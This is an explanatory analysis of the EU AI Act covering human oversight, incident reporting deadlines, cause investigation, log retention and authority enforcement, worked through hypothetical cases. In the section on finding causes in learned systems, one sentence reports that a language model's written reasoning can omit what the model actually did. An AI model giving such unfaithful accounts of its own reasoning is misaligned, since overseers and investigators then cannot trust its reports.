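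The drivers received a clear request to take over, which the supervisor of a ranking program may never get, but pressing a stop button is simpler than steering a car. The wide range of reaction times matters to providers because a design that works only if the overseer reacts in the average time will fail with many overseers, especially those who have other work to do.

### What critics say, and the replies

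The critics' main argument is that people may not be able to oversee AI systems as effectively as Article 14 assumes. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) says that adding a human is not a complete solution, because studies have found that people oversee algorithmic decisions poorly. It adds that overseers need enough insight into the system to have something to examine. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a related criticism, that the law mandates human oversight without a precedent for what this involves and leaves providers a lot of room for interpretation.

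If the critics are right, a stop control could make matters worse. A provider could cite it as proof of safety, and an overseer who failed to use it would be blamed for a fault in the software.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) replies that much of the criticism confuses two roles. In the first, a person is part of every decision, which is how the paper reads the GDPR's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. In the second, a person supervises a running process and can step in without handling each case. The paper argues that Article 14 concerns the second role and may protect people better. A recruiter who has to approve 500 of an AI screener's rankings a day will probably approve most of them without much thought. A colleague who checks weekly rejection rates by age group may never read a CV, but is much more likely to notice discrimination and stop the screener.

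This reply is convincing for faults that form a pattern, but weaker for a single dangerous error, such as one wrongly ranked emergency call, because weekly figures can't reveal it in time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also concedes that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be when there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

Others accept the evidence on human weakness and treat it as a design problem. The studies reviewed in *Trust and Transparency in AI* divide the conditions for effective oversight into the system's technical design, the overseer's characteristics and the surroundings. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that research has paid too little attention to the overseer's job as a whole. For example, a bank that gives its overseer a better screen but doubles the caseload may not improve oversight at all. *Data Governance for Generative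 and Agentic AI* likewise calls oversight an organisational problem first and an interface problem second.

Some developers limit the need for a last-minute stop by making the system pause regularly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields, in which 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If an agent has to wait for approval before it sends rejection emails, the emails are delayed when the overseer isn't paying attention, rather than all being sent. But people can approve these requests as carelessly as they approve rankings.

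A deployer can measure how careful its overseers are. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users trust the system too much. The test must keep those outputs away from real applicants or patients, and it needs enough cases to give a reliable estimate. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Given the results in *Looks Fine to Me*, staff who have just seen an obvious failure will probably catch more errors than they would on an ordinary day, so the planted errors should come at unexpected moments and after long runs of correct output.

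*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until the high-risk rules apply, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback exists in practice. An emergency-call centre that now buys a program to rank calls could make payment conditional on a successful drill, in which its own night staff handle peak call volume and the program is switched off halfway through.

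## How quickly must each company report and act?

A provider must correct a faulty high-risk system immediately, but the Act sets no deadline in days. It must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

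These limits will matter only once the high-risk rules apply, as Latvia's central bank confirms on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

### How fast is "immediately"?

The European Commission's text of Article 20 requires the provider to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". Retraining can take weeks, but the provider can usually stop the harm immediately. If the maker of a CV screener learns that the program marks down older applicants, it can switch off the rankings the same day and release a retrained version six weeks later. Leaving the rankings on for those six weeks would be hard to defend. If the only fault is a missing document, the provider can leave the program running but has to start on the document at once.

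The provider must also act immediately to investigate a known risk and tell the authorities about it.

The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to report a suspected risk "without undue delay" and a serious incident "immediately". The article sets no time limit for suspending use, but a deployer that suspects a danger has little excuse for waiting.

The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting interprets a deployer's duty to report "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. It also says a provider under investigation should respond to authorities within 24 hours. Neither deadline applies to repairs, though an authority might cite them to show how quickly companies are expected to act under the Act.

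### The limits for incident reports

| Incident | When the report is due | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | Immediately after the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
| A person's death | As soon as the company suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |

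A provider that finds a likely link between its AI system and an incident on the third day must report it then rather than wait for the outer limit. Under the European Commission's text of Article 73, the 15-day period must also take account of the incident's severity, so a provider should report a life-threatening injury faster than damage to a warehouse.

A breach of EU law protecting individuals is a widespread infringement if it harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or the company is based. It also counts as widespread if the same company is committing the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. The draft guidance applies the two-day limit only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

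A provider's deadline can therefore depend on how many countries its customers are in. It has up to 15 days to report a screener that rejects candidates by ethnicity in one country, but only two days if the same version does this in three countries, compared with ten after a death. The two-day deadline is probably so short because several authorities need to act together before the harm spreads further.

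A company may be unable to establish within two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, in which case the draft guidance calls for an initial report. But if the Commission's broad reading of the exemption for critical infrastructure is right, the two-day limit will apply mainly to disruptions caused by other kinds of high-risk systems.

Article 73(5) lets a company submit an incomplete first report if necessary to report on time. The company must then submit a complete report, but the Act sets no deadline for it.

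### Whose awareness starts the clock?

Under Article 73, the final deadline for reporting an incident is counted from the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. On a strict reading, the provider's time starts running as soon as the deployer knows. On a more lenient reading, the deployer's awareness counts only if the deployer must file the report itself because it cannot reach the provider.

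The wording somewhat supports the lenient reading. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase to describe who may submit an incomplete report, and there "where applicable" can only refer to cases in which the deployer reports. The strict reading also has an absurd consequence, because if a hospital kept an incident to itself for 16 days, the provider would miss a 15-day deadline before hearing about it.

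On the other hand, Article 73 closely follows the EU's medical device regulation, which has the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days but counts them only from when the manufacturer becomes aware, so lawmakers must have had some reason to add the deployer in Article 73. The strict reading would also push providers to set up fast channels for complaints.

The European Commission's draft is unclear about whether the deployer's awareness can also start the provider's deadline. In its main passage on deadlines, time runs from the provider's awareness alone, but its passage on critical infrastructure refers to the awareness of the "provider/deployer". The more lenient reading, that only the provider's awareness counts, seems better, but a provider that can meet the stricter deadline has good reason to do so.

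It is also unclear who inside a company must know about an incident before the reporting period starts. Under guidance on medical devices, the period starts on the day any employee or representative of the manufacturer first receives the information. Under guidance on data breaches, it starts only when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Given where Article 73 comes from, an authority might well prefer the device rule. The period would then start when a support agent opens an email about the incident on a Friday, even if the safety team doesn't read it until the following Wednesday.

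The EU's general rules on time limits, in Regulation 1182/71, determine how to count the days. Counting starts the day after the event and includes weekends and public holidays. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days, so a provider that becomes aware of a widespread infringement on a Friday has until the end of Tuesday.

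### Who receives the report?

The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so a provider whose faulty update harms people in five countries has to report to five authorities. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, the draft guidance uses the deployer's business location. For a bank's credit scorer, the authority is usually the bank's financial supervisor.

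The July 2026 amendment created an exception, which appears in the European Commission's text of *Article 75*. Providers of high-risk systems for which the AI Office is solely responsible report to that office, within the same time limits. One example is a model developer that builds an emergency-call program on its own model.

The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where the harm occurred. Suppose an American developer with a representative in Ireland supplies an emergency-call program to a centre in Portugal, and a caller dies. Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office would send the information to the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority would have to rely on the call centre, which has its own duty to inform it, or on the general duty of authorities to cooperate.

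If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 26 applies the reporting rules in Article 73 to the deployer, with the necessary changes. The European Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A small vendor whose support desk closes for the weekend could easily count as unreachable.

The deployer then has to report. Apparently it also has to investigate and take corrective action, since Article 73 requires both. A call centre can't retrain a model it did not build, but it can stop using the program, keep the logs and describe what happened, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more. It is less clear where the deployer should report if the AI Office supervises the missing provider. The exception in Article 75(1a) mentions only providers, which suggests that the deployer reports to the national authority.

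The Act does not specify whether the deployer's duty lapses if the provider answers on the third day. The provider has its own duty to report once it knows, so the two companies need to agree who will file. Until one has filed, each should assume it must.

### A death in March 2028

In this hypothetical case, an emergency-call program ranks a call about chest pain as minor, the ambulance arrives late and the caller dies. The call centre is the deployer, and the provider hears about the incident four days after the centre does. The example assumes the program is not a medical device. Software that sorts patients by symptoms may be one, and its maker would then report the death under device law, also within ten days.

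| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | The caller dies. The centre knows about the death but has no reason to connect it with the program. |
| Monday 6 March | A supervisor replays the call and suspects the ranking. The centre should suspend use of the program and inform the provider, then the authority. |
| Tuesday 7 March | The 24 hours that the draft guidance allows the centre run out. |
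| Friday 10 March | The provider finally hears from the centre. Since it now suspects a causal link, its report is due immediately. |
| Monday 13 March | Outer limit, counted from the death |
| Thursday 16 March | Outer limit, counted from the centre's awareness |
| Monday 20 March | Outer limit, counted from the provider's awareness |

The centre has broken Article 26 by waiting four days. The provider has done nothing wrong so far, but under the strict reading it would have six days left instead of ten. If an authority counted from the death, the provider would have only three.

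These differences matter less than they seem to, because after a death a suspicion is enough to make the report due. The provider has that suspicion on 10 March, when it receives the centre's message. It should file a short first report that day or, at the latest, on Monday 13 March, which meets every version of the outer limit. In that report, it can identify the centre and the program's version, describe the call, and say that the cause is still under investigation.

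The provider must protect other callers without waiting for the authority. If the program has a defect, Article 20 requires the provider to correct it immediately at every centre that uses the program. But the provider must inform the authority before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, which is another reason to report on the first day. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

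Suppose the centre did write to the provider on 6 March, but nobody read the message until the 10th. Under the draft guidance, the provider would count as unreachable by the evening of 7 March, and the centre would have to file the Article 73 report itself, by 16 March at the latest. The provider would be at fault for the four-day delay, which a contract naming a contact available at all hours would have prevented.

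If the caller suffers brain damage but lives, the general limit of 15 days applies. It ends on Tuesday 21 March if counted from when the centre became aware. If counted from when the provider became aware, it ends on Saturday 25 March and so runs on to Monday 27 March. If the patient then dies in hospital on 17 March, the ten-day limit becomes relevant, but the Act does not specify whether it starts afresh. If it doesn't, the provider has only until 20 March. An early first report about the injury would avoid the problem.

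### Deadlines under other laws

The same event may trigger reporting duties under other EU laws. Most of them require a first report much sooner than the AI Act does.

| Law | Who reports what | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers: serious incidents | Immediately; at most 15, 10 or 2 days | Complete report, no fixed date |
| Medical device regulation | Manufacturers: serious incidents with devices | Immediately; at most 15, 10 or 2 days | Follow-up and final reports |
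| GDPR | Organisations in control of personal data: data breaches that may put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Further details in phases |
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations: significant cybersecurity incidents | 24 hours | Notification after 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| DORA | Financial firms: major IT incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after that |

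NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers IT failures in finance. Both can require a first report within a day because that report is mainly a warning. A power company knows when its control room has stopped working, and it can explain why later. The AI Act's reporting duty depends on cause and harm, which usually take longer to establish. Medical-device law has the same difficulty and nearly the same deadlines.

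Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must give an early warning within 24 hours.

These cybersecurity and data laws would not normally apply to the wrongly ranked call, because nobody attacked the program or lost any data. If an intruder had altered the rankings and copied callers' health records, the centre might have to send a warning under NIS2 within 24 hours and a report under the GDPR within 72 hours. The provider might have to report the death under the AI Act and also send a warning under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours.

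The exemptions in Article 73(9) and (10) reduce the overlap by limiting what some companies must report under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights. For medical devices, each member state chooses the authority that receives those reports. The Act's time limits still apply to anything a company must report under it.

For example, an update to a bank's in-house credit scorer takes it down for a day and also makes it reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the outage is a major incident, the bank must report it under DORA within hours. On the European Commission's reading, the bank must also report the discrimination under the AI Act within 15 days, or within 2 days if the infringement is widespread. The two teams that handle these reports may not know about each other's work.

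### Plans for a single reporting point

The EU is considering a single place to file many of these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, the larger package from which lawmakers split the AI amendment. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the expected saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and apply it only to breaches likely to cause a high risk.

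Unlike the AI amendment, the plan is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy, so an early agreement looks unlikely.

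Even if the Commission's proposal passes, the single reporting point may do little for AI incidents. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the plan as a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. The proposal covers laws including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, but not Article 73 of the AI Act. A company could report the intruder's attack once for several authorities but would still have to report the death separately.

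### Objections to the deadlines

One criticism is that the limits are too long. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's briefing, includes early warning among the purposes of reporting. Ten days is a long time to wait for a warning about a lethal fault. If 40 call centres each handle 60 calls an hour, the program will rank 576,000 calls in that time.

The reporting deadline doesn't delay the other duties. The provider must correct the program immediately and the centre must suspend it, whether or not anyone has filed a report. This works if the companies recognise the danger. But if the provider wrongly decides that the death was a one-off, an authority needs the report before it can disagree, so every day of delay in reporting matters.

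Companies tend to worry that the limits are too short, especially the two days for a widespread infringement. Discrimination by a screener shows up as a statistical pattern, which may take weeks to confirm across several countries. The Act partly addresses this concern by accepting incomplete reports and by counting the time only from when a company becomes aware of the incident. One odd figure in a monthly report does not yet make a company aware of an infringement. But this rule gives more time to a provider that analyses its data slowly, and only the provider's separate duty to monitor the system limits that advantage.

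The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says that duplicate reporting was among businesses' biggest concerns and that the European Commission's draft guidance provides "much-needed clarity" on it. The draft is clear about banks and medical devices, but less clear about other regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The Commission accepts in the draft that makers of these products may have to report the same incident under two laws, and promises to explain the overlap later. In its *AI Act* (2025) consultation, published with the draft, the Commission also asked companies for examples of overlap.

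Companies must first work out whether there is anything to report, which can be difficult. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the whole process depends on classifying an incident as serious, and criticises the Act for being vague about this. The industry criticism that DLA Piper describes is also practical, since companies struggle to write reporting procedures around undefined terms. An employee who finds a suspicious case needs a rule to follow, and "infringement of obligations" gives little guidance.

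An incomplete first report helps a company that lacks facts, but not one that is unsure what the law means. Under medical-device law, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal time limit. The AI Act has no such rule, so a provider that does not report a doubtful case risks an authority disagreeing after the deadline has passed.

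## What must be recorded about the cause?

A provider must investigate why its high-risk system endangered or harmed people, but the Act has few rules on what the provider must record. The phrase "root-cause analysis" does not appear in the Act. Providers have to piece the duty together from seven articles.

| Article | What it requires | How long records must last |
|---|---|---|
| 20(2) | A provider that knows its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes | No period given |
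| 73(6) | A provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action | No period given |
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control | At least six months |
| 17 | The provider must have a written quality management system | See Article 18 |
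| 18 | The provider must keep its technical and quality-system documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

If a system breaks a requirement but is not dangerous, the European Commission's text of Article 20 does not expressly require the provider to find the cause, though the provider can seldom repair a fault properly without knowing it. Even when a system is dangerous, the article says the provider must tell the authorities about the nature of the non-compliance and the corrective action, but does not mention telling them the cause.

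Article 20 requires the provider to investigate "in collaboration with the reporting deployer, where applicable". That deployer may be the only company that knows which settings its staff chose. If 200 employers use a CV screener and one reports a fault, the duty to collaborate does not extend to the other 199, so the provider needs contracts that oblige them to help.

Article 17, in Osborne Clarke's copy, lists 13 things a quality management system must cover. They include procedures for modifying the system, reporting incidents and keeping records, but not corrective action or finding causes. The ten-year rule in Article 18 does not mention logs, investigation findings or a working copy of the model. Findings may count as quality-system documentation, and a cautious provider would treat them that way. The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market, so a provider could lawfully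 discard the file on a fault from year nine after only a year.

### Six months is a minimum

Article 12 requires logs that help companies recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

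The provider of a CV screener decides what to log. If it logs only an applicant number, a score and a time, it can tell that scores changed, but not why. To investigate a fault, it also needs the software version, the employer's settings and either the CV or a reference to where the employer stores it.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Discrimination in hiring can take longer than six months to detect, so a company that automatically deletes a hiring system's logs at that point may still break the Act.

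Keeping these records can conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The Act allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. A provider can ease this conflict by deleting individual entries but keeping monthly statistics, such as the share of women and men that each software version accepted.

### How to repair a system without destroying the evidence

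After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The EU's medical device regulation has the same rule, which makes sense there because an engineer who takes apart a failed infusion pump may destroy the only evidence of the fault.

Read literally, Article 73(6) restricts only investigations that alter the system, not repairs. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets it more broadly, to cover any change that could hamper the assessment, so almost any repair would require notice. Its examples include updating the software or changing the configuration of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

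The provider can still meet its duty to correct a faulty system immediately, even though a patch replaces the version that failed. It only has to inform the authority first, without needing permission or waiting for a reply, so it can send a message and install the patch ten minutes later.

Notice alone does not preserve any evidence, however. If the provider then overwrites the faulty version, it may have followed the rule, but nobody can test that version again. Software has an advantage over a pump here, because the provider can make an exact copy before repairing anything. A sensible order would be:

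1. Block access to the system, or switch to the fallback, without deleting anything. Pause automatic log deletion and any continuing learning.
2. Copy the model, the code and its software libraries, the settings, the logs and the inputs of the affected cases. Copy the training data too, or record exactly which version of it the provider used.
3. Calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store the hashes where the repair team cannot edit them.
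4. Tell the authority what will change and what the provider has preserved.
5. Install the repair and keep the snapshot for the investigation.

The provider cannot take a snapshot of everything. If its screener uses another company's model over the internet, the provider can record the model's version number, but only the supplier can preserve the model itself. A bank's live data feed may also have changed by the time anyone investigates.

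The rule on alterations also applies too late to preserve some evidence. Suppose a patient dies on Monday, a routine update replaces the program on Tuesday, and the provider first hears of the death on Friday. The provider has broken no rule, but the version that ranked the call is gone unless the provider archives every release. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) advises companies to include steps for preserving evidence in their incident procedures in advance.

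### What the draft report form asks for

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), the form that accompanies the draft guidance, is the closest thing to an official format for recording the cause.

| Part of the form | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Administration | Receiving authority; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; type of report; kind of harm; contact details; reports already made under other laws |
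| AI system | EU database number, name, intended purpose, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions |
| Incident | What went wrong, its effects and the likely causality; estimated number of users affected; who operated the system; remedial action; who first reported the incident |
| Provider's analysis, first report | Preliminary findings, first corrective or preventive actions, further investigations planned |
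| Provider's analysis, final report | Possible root causes or contributing factors, and a conclusion; whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate |
| General comments | Free text |

A first or follow-up report must give the expected date of the next one, which partly makes up for the Act's lack of a deadline for the complete report. The form also lets a provider submit a final report explaining why an incident turned out not to be reportable. A provider that is unsure whether it must report can therefore file on time and, if no report was due, explain why later. Under a standard disclaimer, submitting the form is not an admission that the system failed or caused the harm.

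The form still shows its origin in medical devices. It has a field for the "manufacturer awareness date", and its fields for serial, batch and firmware numbers suit a pump better than a CV screener. It has no separate fields for training data, decision thresholds or an underlying general-purpose model. The field for "users affected" could also mislead authorities. The user of a CV screener is the employer, so a provider could enter "1" for an incident that harmed 5,000 applicants.

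The final report needs to give only "possible" root causes, and the form has no field for evidence that the repair worked. It also has no field for similar incidents, although the EU's form for medical devices has one. Providers can put this information in the free-text boxes, but authorities will find it hard to compare reports if each provider chooses what to include.

### What quality standards add

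In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17. It has had the legal status of a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's research service reported in October that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

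CEN-CENELEC's consultation draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines corrective action more strictly than the Act does, as eliminating the cause of a non-conformity and preventing its recurrence. Under the Act, a recall is a corrective action even if nobody learns why the system failed. The draft requires the provider to determine the causes, check whether its other AI systems have the same fault, and review whether the correction worked. The provider must also review its quality system if an investigation finds that it was inadequate.

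Most of these steps, and the rule on what to document, come from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. CEN-CENELEC adopted the documentation rule unchanged in the draft. That rule covers the nature of the non-conformity, the actions taken and their results, but not the cause. The draft mentions root cause analysis only as an example of the findings a provider "should" record after a serious incident, and in standards "should" marks a recommendation. A provider could therefore meet every requirement in the draft without recording why its system failed.

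Medical-device practice is stricter. ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers, requires records of investigations as well as corrective actions. Device makers must also verify that a correction does not make the device less safe or put it in breach of other rules. That check would be valuable for AI models, because retraining can fix one fault and introduce another. EU device law also requires the manufacturer to send the authority a final report with its findings. Device makers can add the AI requirements to their existing ISO 13485 system.

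Providers should take their reporting deadlines from the Act, not the draft standard. The draft lists the two-day limit for critical infrastructure but not for widespread infringements, so a provider that relied on the draft could report a biased screener used in three countries almost two weeks late.

### Why causes are hard to find in learned systems

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace a wrong result to a particular line of code. A trained model may have millions of numerical weights, all adjusted together during training, and no single weight contains a rule such as "prefer men". The European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example.

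That is true of a complete explanation, but an investigator seldom needs one. It is usually enough to know which change would have prevented the fault, and experiments can often answer that:

- **Replay:** run the affected cases through the preserved version to see whether the fault recurs.
- **Paired inputs:** change one detail of a CV, such as the applicant's first name, and compare the scores.
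- **Component swaps:** replace one part of the system at a time with its earlier version.
- **Retraining:** train the model again without the suspect data.

Each method can mislead. A model that ignores first names may still pick up indirect signs of sex, such as parental leave. Explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score, can give conflicting answers about the same decision, as Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues documented in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

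The results of retraining are hard to interpret because training involves chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained models that differed only in their random starting point. The models scored about equally well on standard tests but behaved differently under new conditions. If a provider removes some data, retrains once and finds that a bias has shrunk, the reason may be chance rather than the removed data.

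Repeating the training helps. Suppose the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation *s* of 2 percentage points. If the provider trains *n* models with the suspect data and *n* without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

*s* × √(2/*n*)

With five runs of each kind, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a 2-point reduction in the gap is only weak evidence that the data contributed. With 20 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the same reduction is strong evidence. Training 40 models costs little for a small credit scorer, but most companies could not afford it for a large language model.

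A language model can also write down reasons for rejecting an applicant, but they are weak evidence of the cause because written reasoning can leave out what the model did, as in Google's training run. An investigator should test a stated reason like any other hypothesis, by changing the relevant detail in the CV and checking whether the decision changes.

### A hiring filter that was biased for eight months

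In this hypothetical case, a provider installs version 3.2 of its CV filter at a large employer on 1 February 2029. On 1 October, the employer notices that the filter accepts far fewer women than men. Both companies delete logs after six months, so the oldest remaining entry is from 1 April. The employer receives 2,000 applications a month, so the logs for 4,000 applications are gone. The companies should first stop the automatic deletion, because it removes the records of about 65 more applications every day.

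The remaining logs cover 5,000 women and 7,000 men. The filter accepted 20% of the women and 32% of the men, a gap far too large to be chance. The provider has four possible explanations:

- The retrained model in version 3.2 is biased.
- The new parser, the software that extracts dates and job titles from CVs, makes mistakes.
- The employer changed its settings.
- The employer's job adverts started attracting different applicants.

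The provider cannot make the usual comparison of results before and after the update because every log from before February is gone. However, it archived version 3.1, and the employer still has the CVs from April onwards. The provider therefore runs all 12,000 applications through each combination of old and new components, using the employer's current settings.

| Parser | Model | Women accepted | Men accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
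|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Old | New | 29% | 32% | 3 |
| New | Old | 28% | 32% | 4 |
| New | New | 20% | 32% | 12 |

The applicants and settings are the same in all four runs, so neither can explain why the gap grows from 2 points to 12. The new model alone adds 1 point and the new parser alone adds 2. The other 7 appear only when the two are used together. The provider inspects the parser's output and finds part-time jobs recorded as employment gaps. The old model gave employment gaps little weight, but the new one penalises them heavily, and more of the women had worked part-time.

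The record should list both changes as causes, because the large gap appeared only when they were combined. Each team had tested its own component and found only a small effect, but nobody had tested the combination for differences between women and men. This organisational failure belongs in the record as much as the technical one, because it could cause a different fault in the next release.

The Act has no format for a full cause record. For this case, a sound one might contain the following:

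| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Version 3.2 installed on 1 February; recruiters remark on male-dominated shortlists in May but have nobody to tell; pattern confirmed, deletion stopped, snapshot made and authority informed on 1 October |
| Versions | Parser, model, settings and training data for 3.1 and 3.2, with file hashes |
| Reproduction | The preserved version 3.2 again accepts 20% of the women and 32% of the men |
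| Competing explanations | Changed settings and applicants ruled out as causes of the 10-point increase; the original 2-point gap still unexplained |
| Human and organisational causes | Separate release tests; no test of the whole system by sex; no channel for recruiters' concerns |
| Chosen action | Filter disabled on 1 October; old parser restored on 2 October, with recruiters reading every rejected CV; corrected parser and a model that gives less weight to employment gaps to follow |
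| Proof that it worked | Results of the same replay with the corrected version, tests on new CVs that differ only in part-time work, and three months of acceptance rates by sex |
| Missing evidence | No logs or CVs from February and March |

The provider also has to check whether the corrected version needs a new conformity assessment.

According to the replay, version 3.1 would have accepted 1,500 of the 5,000 women. Version 3.2 accepted only 1,000, so about 500 women lost a place on a shortlist. If the filter behaved the same way in February and March, roughly 170 more women lost a place, but nobody can now identify them from the logs. The provider's installation records show that version 3.2 was running in those months, but not which settings the employer used.

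Article 18 would have required the provider to keep the description of version 3.1 for ten years, but not the model itself. A provider that kept only the required documents could not have run the old model, so it could not have separated the effect of the update from the effect of a change in the applicants.

An authority could also question the six-month deletion. To compare results before and after a fault, a company needs logs that cover both the time it takes to notice the fault (*T*) and a baseline period before it began (*B*). The retention period *R* therefore has to satisfy:

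*R* ≥ *T* + *B*

Here, *T* was eight months, so with a two-month baseline the companies would have needed to keep logs for at least ten months. If data protection rules prevented them from keeping full entries that long, 16 monthly totals, one for each sex in each of the eight months, would still have shown that the gap opened in February. The same totals for December and January would have supplied the baseline.

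## What can authorities order when a company does not act?

A national market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system that breaks the Act within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from the national market and fine the company. For some systems the AI Office has these powers instead, and it can add a penalty for each day of delay. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published an order to withdraw, recall or disable a system under the Act.

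### From suspicion to a ban

Article 79, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires an authority to evaluate an AI system once the authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. The evaluation covers every rule in the Act that applies to the system. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must work with the national body that protects them, such as an equality body. A rejected job applicant can prompt an evaluation by complaining. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to an investigation.

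If the evaluation finds a breach, these steps follow:

| Step | Usual time limit | Limit for prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | Set by the authority; at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter period | The same |
| If the company fails, the authority provisionally bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system, and notifies the Commission and the other states | No fixed period; notice "without undue delay" | The same |
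| Another state's authority or the Commission may object | 3 months from the notification | 30 days |
| If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified | 6 months from the notification | 60 days |

A provider that can't retrain and reassess its system within 15 working days can still comply by disabling it until the repair is ready.

The authority addresses its order to the "relevant operator", which can be any company in the supply chain. It can order an importer to recall a program even though the importer has no duty to do so on its own initiative.

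A provisional ban covers only one country. The company must correct the system throughout the EU, but if it doesn't, customers in other countries may keep using the faulty version. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, authorities in those countries must presume that the system breaks the rules unless their own investigation shows otherwise. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, the country that imposed it must lift it.

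### The right to be heard, and the seven-day rule

Before an authority issues an order, Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 gives the company at least 10 working days to respond. The authority must also state its exact grounds and explain how the company can challenge the order. Those 10 days and the 15 working days for compliance can give a provider five weeks between learning of the authority's plans and facing a ban. In that time, a CV screener that 200 employers use could reject many applicants.

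The authority can issue an order without first hearing the company if the matter is too urgent. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The urgency can relate to health, safety or another public interest that the law protects, which under the AI Act should include fundamental rights.

The authority will often need this exception after a serious incident, because Article 73(8) requires it to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the provider's report. In the example of the emergency caller who died in March 2028, if the provider reported on Friday 10 March, the authority would have to act by Friday 17 March. Even if it invited the provider to comment on the day of the report, the normal hearing period would run until 24 March, so it would have to act first and hear the provider later.

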